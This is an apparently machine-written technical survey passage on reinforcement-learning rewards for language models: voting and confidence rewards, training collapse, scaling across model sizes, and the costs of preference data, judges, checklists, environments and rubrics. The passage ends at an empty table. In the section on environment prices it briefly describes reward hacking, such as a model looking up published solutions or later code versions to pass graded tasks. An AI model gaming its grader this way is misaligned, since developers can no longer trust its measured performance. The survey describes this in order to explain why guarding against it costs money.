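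Zuo and colleagues, who cite the warning about relying on Qwen, report gains on instruction-tuned models from several families, including two of the Llama models that Shao and colleagues tested:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
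| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 1.9 → 2.5 | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 |
| Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 |

This is the best evidence that voting can improve instruction-tuned models outside the Qwen family. Why the two teams disagree about Llama is unclear. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 48.6 on MATH-500 in one experiment and 36.8 in the other, so the teams must have prompted or sampled it differently. Zuo and colleagues also found TTRL sensitive to the sampling temperature and the number of passes over the questions. They made 10 passes over MATH-500 and 80 over the much smaller AIME set.

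Part of TTRL's gain may come from finishing answers within the token limit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many were probably cut off. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. On the hardest problems, the score rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model, and instruction-tuned models should have less trouble finishing.

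The gains extend to science but are smaller. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 30.8 to 34.1 and Qwen3-8B from 48.1 to 53.0, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1 to 27.7. Each question has only four options, so a wrong answer is more likely to win the majority vote and be rewarded. *What If Consensus Lies?* also describes an extension of TTRL to questions about images. In all these tasks, a program can tell whether two final answers agree, but there is no obvious way to hold a similar vote on letters or summaries.

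### Confidence rewards on base and instruction-tuned models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested self-certainty and both entropy rewards, but not voting. They trained several Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems and followed their scores over 80 steps. With self-certainty as the reward, MATH-500 scores changed as follows:

| Model | Before | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
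|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 52.2 |

The base model Qwen2.5-3B improved for about 20 steps and then lost more than it had gained. Its instruction-tuned version got worse from the start, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 86.0 to 74.5. The entropy rewards were no better for the instruction-tuned version. With token-level entropy as the reward, its MATH-500 score had fallen to 52.4 by step 40, and training broke down before step 60.

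The base model's early gain came from better answer formatting. Before training, it solved 291 MATH-500 problems but presented only 260 of the answers in the required form. After 20 steps, it solved 289 and presented 288 in that form. After 40 steps, it solved only 261, all in the required form. (The paper gives the 40-step total as 235, but the separate counts in its table add up to 261.) The instruction-tuned version presumably used the required form already, so its score only declined.

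Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to initial entropy. To test this, they mixed the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model began with entropy of 0.49 or more and improved considerably. The 20% mixture began at 0.44 and the instruction-tuned model itself at 0.38, and both hardly improved. But mixing in more of the instruction-tuned model presumably also improves the format of the answers, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

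They also count Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as base models, which is doubtful. He and colleagues use the name Qwen3-1.7B for the instruction-tuned version and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for the base model. Qwen3-4B also solved half of the AIME 2025 questions before this training, which would be remarkable for a base model of its size.

If Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B are both instruction-tuned, confidence rewards can help some instruction-tuned models for a while. A reward based on token-level entropy raised Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 score from 59.1 to 79.8 after 60 steps, probably again because of the limit on response length. In examples from the paper, Qwen3-1.7B before this training reaches the right result, then keeps rechecking it until it hits the limit. Training made words such as "wait" and "but" rarer, which at first helped the model finish but later stopped it from catching mistakes. On AIME 2025, where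 the limit was much higher, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 50.0 to 61.5 after 20 steps but had fallen to 30.8 by step 80.

### How soon training collapses

He et al. ran longer tests. With majority voting as the reward on about 17,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B-Base at first did at least as well as it did with correct answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They tried five self-generated rewards with many settings, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

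Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.60, while a hundred tokens at 0.99 have 0.37, so the shorter answer earns more reward even though each of its tokens is less probable. The entropy rewards average over tokens, and the model learnt to raise the average by repeating itself.

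Sampling more answers per question makes the vote more reliable, but it also made training collapse sooner. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted for a full pass through the data with 8. A penalty for drifting from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

The timing also depended on the model:

| Model | Type | Result under majority voting |
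|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | base | almost no correct rewards by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | distilled | over 80% of rewards correct throughout |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | collapsed by step 40 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, built on Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | improved at first, then collapsed later than the base model |

In a wider comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took the longest to collapse of the Llama models, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached complete agreement with itself by step 180, much like its base version. Instruction tuning therefore delayed collapse in Llama but not clearly in Qwen.

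He and colleagues see this as evidence against the entropy explanation, because the base models had higher entropy and still failed sooner. The two findings may be compatible. A base model has more to gain at first from learning the format, while a tuned model can take longer to fail because its majority answers are more often right.

Larger models collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematics training collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from TTRL, with Qwen2.5-32B improving by 18.7 points on average and Qwen2.5-7B by 14.7. They trained on small test sets, so their result concerns early gains and not how long a model can train before it collapses.

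He et al. propose using the collapse to choose models for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They record the step at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards are correct. That step ranged from 14 to 195 across seven models from three families, and the models that collapsed later gained more from RLVR. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than RLVR. Their definition of a correct reward requires correct answers, although they say the test needs none.

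### Small question sets and self-checking

Training on a small set of questions can avoid collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. He et al. think the model memorises answers to a few problems without changing much otherwise. This may be why TTRL often works on small test sets.

The model improved on AIME 2024 and AMC questions even when it trained on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. This is reassuring about the risk of collapse, but it weakens the case that voting itself helps, because Zuo and colleagues compare TTRL mainly with the untrained model and with training on correct answers, not with a control reward such as wrong labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal account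 of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

A model may do better by checking its answers than by voting on them. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and were rewarded for answers they judged correct. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version improved with only one of them. Checking a sum is much easier than finding it, so a model can judge answers correctly even when most of its attempts are wrong. However, a simple program could also check these puzzles, and the experiment covers only Qwen models.

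## The same reward on models from half a billion to 405 billion parameters

Nearly all the experiments that use the same reward on models of different sizes reward correct answers in mathematics. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, the two families with enough sizes to fit a curve, larger instruction-tuned models removed a larger share of their errors when trained on the same number of problems. Test scores don't always show this advantage. Large models have little left to gain on easy tests, and very small ones can't solve hard problems even after training.

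### Tülu 3 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters

The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1 base models of three sizes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports scores after each training stage: instruction tuning, then DPO on synthetic preference data, then RLVR. MATH is the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes.

| Test | Size | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR | Change from RLVR |
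|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | +1.7 |
| | 70B | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 | +0.7 |
| | 405B | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | +7.4 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | +3.3 |
| | 70B | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 0 |
| | 405B | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 | +1.3 |
| IFEval | 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | +1.3 |
| | 70B | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| | 405B | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | +1.0 |

At 8 billion parameters, DPO contributed far more than RLVR on all three tests. The only large gain from RLVR was on MATH at 405 billion parameters. Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025), the announcement of the 405-billion-parameter model, presents this gain as a sign that RLVR works better at larger scale.

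Two things weaken the table as evidence that larger models gain more from this reward. First, DPO had lowered the largest model's MATH score by 3.5 points, so almost half of its 7.4-point gain only made up for this loss. Second, the models trained on different data. The two smaller models used about 30,000 prompts, of which a quarter were MATH problems, a quarter GSM8K problems and half requests with constraints. The 405-billion-parameter model trained only on MATH problems, because it was already close to the maximum on GSM8K and the constraint prompts had hardly helped in early runs. Ai2 suggests that larger models benefit more from specialised data, but the difference in data could also explain why the largest model gained most.

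The largest model, however, may have had more to gain. Its MATH score rose by more than five points in the first 25 steps and was still rising when the team ran out of computing power after 75 steps.

The IFEval gains are weak evidence about the effect of model size. The largest model gained a point although its RLVR data contained no constraints, and a score near 85 on this test has a standard error of 1.5 points. The gains also don't show how much constraint training can achieve, since Pyatkin and colleagues later gained 11 points starting from the same 8-billion-parameter DPO model.

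Lambert and colleagues also tested the two smaller models on benchmarks they had not looked at during development. On DeepMind Mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.3 after instruction tuning, 33.0 after DPO and 35.4 after RLVR. DPO added only 0.7 points, compared with 10.5 on MATH, while RLVR added 2.4, slightly more than on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model scored between 49.4 and 49.8 at all three stages. The team thinks formatting was partly responsible, because the models had learnt to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that MATH often requires and DeepMind Mathematics does not.

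### The OLMo models

The same institute used these three stages on its own OLMo models, whose pretraining differs from Llama's. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the 32-billion-parameter model's average over ten tests as 61.7 after instruction tuning and 68.8 after DPO. RLVR then raised some scores and lowered others, leaving the average at 68.8. Even within this family, the recipe needed adjusting from one size to the next. After one round of RLVR, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse on GSM8K and MATH than an earlier development version, so the team trained it further, finally on MATH alone.

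*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied the three stages to models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It reports gains at every stage for the Think models, which reason at length before answering. A longer run of reinforcement learning improved the 32-billion-parameter model further, and the resulting OLMo 3.1 model scores 96.2 on MATH, 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench.

These scores reflect the whole pipeline, not just RLVR. The two Think models also had separate reinforcement-learning datasets, which included general requests that no program can check, so comparing the two sizes doesn't isolate the effect of size. In this family, the higher constraint scores after RLVR also came with worse answers.

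### One correctness reward on ten base models

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. All ten are base models, so the results don't show directly what an instruction-tuned model would gain. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

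| Base model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 | +8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 | +17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | +14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.2 | 56.8 | +13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | +16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 59.5 | +22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | +11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 | 29.2 | +17.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | +13.3 |
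| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | +22.0 |

Every model improved, and among the general Qwen models only the smallest gained clearly less than the rest. But Zeng and colleagues had to adapt the training to the model, giving weaker models easier problems and simpler prompts, and using a drift penalty ten times as strong for models above 14 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a correctness reward can work on a wide range of base models if the developer adjusts the rest of the training setup.

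Adding a format reward could undo the benefit. When the team also penalised answers without a boxed result, Llama-3.1-8B wrote increasingly long answers without solving more problems, and its training collapsed. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which could already produce the format, got worse later in training.

Nine of the ten models wrote longer answers after training. DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time.

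Longer answers don't necessarily contain better reasoning, so Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for four behaviours in the models' answers to olympiad problems: abandoning a failed approach, checking a result, setting intermediate goals and going through cases one by one.

- The Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters set intermediate goals four to five times as often as before.
- Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mistral-Small-24B checked results and went through cases three to four times as often. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and abandoning failed approaches rose from almost nothing to about half of answers.
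- Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already reasoned in these ways and changed little, although their scores rose by about 15 points.
- Mistral-7B showed little of this behaviour at any point. Some of its long answers were gibberish in several languages, yet its GSM8K score rose from 21.2 to 75.0.

A higher score can thus come with or without new reasoning behaviour. In Mistral-Small-24B, training seems to have done more than make the model's existing good answers more common. The trained model solved more problems in one attempt than the original did in eight, and it still led by at least 13 points when both were allowed up to 128 attempts.

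Zeng and colleagues also tuned Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general instruction dataset, for different lengths of time before applying the correctness reward. The table gives the best average each version reached within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Instruction-tuning steps before reinforcement learning | Best average afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 44.6 |
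| 200 | 38.9 |
| 4,000 | 34.0 |

The team concludes that instruction tuning limits what a model can learn later, because it makes the model imitate one kind of answer and explore less. But Qwen2.5 gives the opposite result.

### What larger models gain from the same problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used GRPO with the same pass-or-fail reward and more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and ran each set-up three times. After training, the instruction-tuned version scored higher than the base version on 500 held-out problems at every size. This may differ from the Mistral result because Alibaba's instruction-tuning data probably suits mathematics better than OpenHermes-2.5 does.

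Their measure of performance is the share of held-out problems the model gets wrong, $L$. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ problems, they fitted

$$\log L = -k(N)\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

Here $E(N)$ sets the model's starting level and $k(N)$ measures how quickly it learns. Multiplying the number of problems by ten multiplies the error rate by $10^{-k}$. As the model grows, $k$ approaches the limit $K_{\max}$, and it is half that limit at $N = N_0$.

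For the instruction-tuned Qwen models, Tan and colleagues estimated $K_{\max} = 0.148$ and $N_0 = 27.2$ billion from models with up to 32 billion parameters. The middle two columns below follow from these values, and the last gives the models' measured accuracy.

| Size | $k$ | Errors removed by ten times as many problems | Final score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.003 | 0.6% | 7.8% |
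| 7B | 0.030 | 7% | 38.0% |
| 32B | 0.080 | 17% | 59.0% |
| 72B | 0.107 | 22% | 61.7% |

A 32-billion-parameter model that gets half the problems wrong would get about 42% wrong after training on ten times as many problems, while the smallest model would hardly change. The learning rate predicted for the 72-billion-parameter model closely matched the measured one.

The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but the limit was lower, at 0.087, and $N_0$ was 11.8 billion. With those values, training on ten times as many problems would remove 8% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama's errors and 16% of a 70-billion-parameter one's. Larger models learn faster in both families, but the largest Llama would learn only about as fast as a Qwen model less than half its size.

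Larger models need more computation per token, so they complete fewer training steps on the same computing budget. A 72-billion-parameter model needs about 2.25 times as much per token as a 32-billion-parameter one. For the same total computation, larger models did better up to 32 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion-parameter one at first. A developer with a small computing budget may therefore do better with the 32-billion-parameter model.

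A developer with too few training problems can reuse them. With the total amount of training fixed, repeating a smaller set up to 25 times worked about as well as using new problems, but repeating it 100 times led to overfitting.

The fit is very close, but the formula can't hold indefinitely. Tan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the curves are S-shaped, with slow progress at the start and end, so the straight line describes only the steep part in the middle. They also ordered the training problems by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them. Many of these problems are probably far too hard for the smallest model, so its slow learning would be partly due to the choice of data. All the models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for each token, unlike DeepSeek-V3 and many other recent large models.

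### When a small model earns no reward

A weak model may need larger groups because GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group fails. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 15% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, compared with 48% of groups of 32. But a group of 32 uses as many answers as four groups of eight, which would give an average of 0.6 groups with a correct answer, rather than 0.48.

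Both studies found that larger groups help when there is enough computing power. After 100 steps, Mistral-Small-24B averaged about six points higher with groups of 32 than with groups of eight, and groups of four made training unstable. Tan and colleagues found that 7-billion-parameter Qwen models learned most per problem with groups of 32, but that smaller groups were better when computing power was limited.

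Easier problems also help. Mistral-7B improved on the easy set but collapsed on the hard one, where it rarely earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of the same size, did best on the hard set and worst on the easy one. The outcome depends on how often the model succeeds at the start, and both pretraining and size affect that.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tests this by varying the starting rate while keeping model size fixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially showed a target behaviour in 3.9% of its answers, and a version with extra supervised training showed it in 26.6%. With a sparse reward, only the second version learnt the behaviour. With a dense reward, which gives more frequent feedback, both exceeded 85%. The dense reward did not always work, however, as Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and reached only 7.0% with it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B learnt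 from both rewards after the extra supervised training, so a small model can learn if it starts with some successes.

Models with fewer than a billion parameters face this problem most often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that, after pretraining, they are less likely than larger models to produce the behaviour the reward should strengthen, so they depend more on an informative reward. It also notes that nearly all published results on training models to search for answers come from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

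With a self-generated reward, a small model may also be too weak to supply good feedback. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) has Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters check their own answers. Scores with one attempt per question rose at every size. With several attempts, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved clearly, while the two smaller ones got slightly worse on AMC and GPQA questions. The paper attributes the difference to larger models being better at checking. In the voting experiments by He and colleagues, however, larger models collapsed sooner, so a larger model may need a checking step to benefit from its own feedback.

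### When a large model has little left to gain

The general Qwen models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* show how much the choice of test matters. The AIME scores average 32 attempts at each question.

| Base model | GSM8K | Gain | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7 → 49.5 | +12.8 | 0.3 → 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.7 → 74.4 | +18.7 | 0.1 → 4.2 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2 → 91.7 | +3.5 | 0.3 → 15.6 | +15.3 |
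| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.6 → 94.4 | +2.8 | 3.4 → 14.2 | +10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9 → 95.9 | +3.0 | 4.5 → 27.2 | +22.7 |

The reward seems to work best on small models when measured on GSM8K and on large models when measured on AIME. The 32-billion-parameter model could gain at most 7.1 points on GSM8K, so its three-point gain removed 42% of its errors, the same share that the 1.5-billion-parameter model removed by gaining 18.7 points. Comparing shares of errors makes the two models look equally successful, but it can't help when a small model solves almost nothing before or after training.

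The same limit applies to the training problems, since under GRPO a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the resources used to develop OLMo 3, reports that the developers discarded prompts the model answered correctly too often. GSM8K was removed from the largest Tülu 3 model's training for the same reason.

The effect of model size is hard to isolate. If every model trains on the same problems, the problems will be too hard for the smallest models, too easy for the largest, or both. Choosing suitable problems for each model avoids this, but then the training data changes along with the size. Tan and colleagues kept the problems the same and Zeng and colleagues changed them, so the two studies measured slightly different things.

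### What developers do not disclose

The range of sizes is still growing, and *Ring-Zero* (2026) covers reinforcement learning from base models with up to a trillion parameters. But measuring a reward's effect requires scores from just before and just after training on it, and these are not public for most of the best-known models. Lambert and colleagues could give only one set of scores each for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku in their comparison tables, but three for each Tülu model. They also note that in November 2024 none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data.

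Releasing a model's parameters solves only part of this problem. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen3-32B has no public base model, so outsiders can't measure how much its later training added. They add that the leading open experiments with RLVR use models whose pretraining data is secret, so it's hard to rule out that the models had already seen the test questions. To address this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, removed reinforcement-learning prompts that overlapped with its earlier training data, and released the model with all its data.

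## What each reward costs beside human preference data

In 2023, an AI judge could compare two answers for less than a tenth of what a human annotator cost, and a program can check an answer for almost nothing. But scoring answers is only one of four costs, and a reward that is cheap in one can be expensive in another. The developer also pays to create the signal (annotators' instructions, test cases or rubrics), to have the model write answers during training, and to adjust the training for each new model.

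### The price of one comparison

Lee and colleagues estimated both prices for choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The post and summaries came to 304 words on average, and Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words. The AI judge read 830 tokens and wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, then did the same with the summaries in reverse order. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written at the time, so the prices were

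$$\text{human: } \frac{304}{50}\times 0.11 = \$0.67, \qquad \text{AI: } 2\,(0.83\times 0.03 + 0.061\times 0.06) = \$0.06$$

The labels in the experiment came from PaLM 2, so $0.06 is what the same work would have cost with GPT-4. The estimate leaves out training the annotators, the higher price of experts, and the work of setting up the judge.

Human comparisons don't seem to have become cheaper since. Digital Divide Data, which sells annotation, puts general comparisons at well under a dollar to several dollars each, and legal or medical ones at much more. AfterQuery, another data company, cites estimates of several dollars for a high-quality comparison. Neither company's page is dated, and both have a commercial interest in the figures.

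AI judging has become far cheaper. NVIDIA claims that running GPT-OSS-120B on its B200 chips costs two cents per million tokens. At that price, 100,000 of Lee and colleagues' labels, at about 1,800 tokens each, would cost about $4, compared with $5,700 at GPT-4's 2023 prices and $67,000 for human annotators. NVIDIA's price is a lower limit from a company that sells the chips, and a judge that reasons at length writes many more tokens. But even with twenty times as many tokens, the labels would cost less than $100.

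The quality of the judge therefore matters more than its price. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, AI judging became reliable with models of GPT-4's class, and GPT-3.5 was not reliable enough. Developers can now afford GPT-OSS-120B, the model in NVIDIA's estimate, and it was much harder to exploit than GPT-4o-mini in the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

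Developers can also pay for human judgment only where it is most useful. Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences* describes a method that sends some pairs to people and the rest to a language model, to get good preference data at a lower price.

### Why human data costs more than its price per comparison

Companies usually buy human comparisons from a data vendor under contract. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and the buyer discards more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. If a third of the comparisons are unusable, each usable one costs 50% more.

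The buyer also needs a working training process before the first batch arrives, because the data is meant to be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team without one may spend the last weeks paying people to compare answers from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

The cost of human preference data recurs because the data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Meta, for example, collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

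People also work too slowly to score answers during reinforcement learning. In the ten-model experiment by Shao and colleagues, a run of 300 steps took about a day, so annotators would have had to score 1,024 answers every five minutes. Developers therefore buy a fixed set of comparisons and use a reward model to score the answers.

### Grading checklists

Checklist feedback needs no human labels but takes a lot of computation. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues report that a 72-billion-parameter judge took roughly four days on eight H100 GPUs to grade pairs of answers to 130,000 instructions. That is about 770 GPU-hours, or 21 GPU-seconds per instruction. They trained on only 40% of the pairs, so grading took about 53 GPU-seconds per pair used. These figures exclude the computation for writing the checklists.

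If an H100 costs $1 an hour, grading costs about $770 in total, or 0.6 cents per instruction, and this cost rises in proportion to the hourly price. Human comparisons at $0.67 each would be cheaper only if an H100 cost more than $113 an hour.

Much of the time goes on scoring each checklist item 25 times. Viswanathan and colleagues also tried fewer scores:

| Scores per item | Hours on eight H100s | GPU-hours |
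|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 256 |
| 5 | 40 | 320 |
| 10 | 72 | 576 |
| 25 | 92 | 736 |

Reducing the number of scores from 25 to 5 saves only 57% of the time, probably because the judge has to read the request and answer however many scores it gives. The models trained on fewer scores did about as well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench the gains were less consistent, with clear losses on content constraints, where checklist feedback had helped most. Using fewer scores may lose some of the checklist's main benefit.

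Training took about three hours on the same eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Grading used about 30 times as much computation, and Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that many developers could not afford it.

### Program checks and the training run

When a program checks the responses, nearly all the computation goes to the training run. Pyatkin and colleagues made 60,000 to 100,000 prompts from only 29 types of constraint they wrote by hand and 25 from IFEval. They could make this many because most types have blanks for a number or a keyword. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert calls the label free when code can check the constraint.

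Training for 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs, or about 192 GPU-hours. Runs from base models may have taken longer because they allowed up to 10,240 tokens per answer, five times the usual limit.

Reinforcement learning requires the model to keep writing new answers, whereas DPO can reuse a fixed set of answer pairs. OpenAI's prices reflect this difference. OpenAI bills preference training by the number of tokens in the dataset, while its *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, or $2,400 for a 24-hour run.

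Self-generated rewards need no labels or judge, but voting requires the model to sample extra answers. Zuo and colleagues used half of the sampled answers only to make the vote more reliable. A confidence reward needs no extra answers because it uses probabilities the model has already computed.

### Environments that cost thousands of dollars

Verifiers become expensive when the model has to use software instead of writing an answer. The developer then needs an environment for the model to act in, such as a copy of a website or spreadsheet program, and tasks with a grader for each. Barber and Denain (2026) interviewed 18 people in this business for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, published by the research institute Epoch AI.

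| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely up to $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | often six or seven figures per quarter |

One environment can support hundreds of tasks. A $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the price of each task. Exclusive rights to tasks cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights, which let the supplier sell the same tasks to other developers.

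Part of the price of an environment is for preventing reward hacking. A model may search for a published solution or look up later versions of the code it is supposed to fix, and one founder told Barber and Denain that checking for this takes many rounds of revision. Language models can generate environments automatically. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a survey of environments, puts the average cost of one such method, AutoEnv, at about $4 per environment. But a researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that many quickly generated copies of websites are too buggy to be useful.

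Cheap tasks can also waste the computation spent training on them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model will soon use 500,000 tokens to attempt a difficult task, at $15 per million tokens, and will make 64 attempts:

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. They argue that saving money on a $100 task makes little sense when training on it costs that much.

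The estimate is probably too high. The $15 is the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, and such prices normally include a profit. The group size of 64 is attributed to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 answers per question. Using 16 would reduce the cost to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. The half-million tokens were a forecast, and Erdil and colleagues put the average at the time at about 100,000. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so it gains if laboratories pay more for them. The argument still holds at $600, though it justifies a lower price per task.

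### Rubrics written by experts

The main expense of a rubric is expert labour. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Surge AI, a company that sells expert data, produced 1,000 training prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each. An expert wrote each prompt and a reference answer, and then the criteria. A second expert reviewed the result, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

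Rubric writers also tested each criterion on the AI judge. They graded an answer by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict. Then they edited the answer to change the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge marked the words "his heart" as a violation. The writer had to rewrite the criterion to specify what counted as poetic alliteration.

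Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that expert rubrics cost more but give no price. If an expert prompt and its rubric cost as much as one of the tasks Barber and Denain priced, 1,000 such prompts with rubrics would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. The judge adds a recurring cost during training, because each time the model trains on a typical prompt, the judge has to give 304 verdicts, one for each of 19 criteria (the median) on each of 16 answers.

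Training on about 900 of these prompts raised the share of criteria that Qwen3-4B met on held-out prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters met 73.9% without this training. The smaller model's scores also rose on two outside benchmarks, by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge. These results come from a single run of one small model, and the company that did the training sells rubrics.

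The experiment has no run with AI-written rubrics for the same prompts, so it doesn't show that the experts were worth the extra money. Mehta and colleagues cite other work in which human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than AI-written ones. But in the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, training on physicians' rubrics did no better than training on AI-written rubrics based on reference answers.

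### Costs that recur with each new model

| Reward | Creating the signal | Scoring | What a new model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
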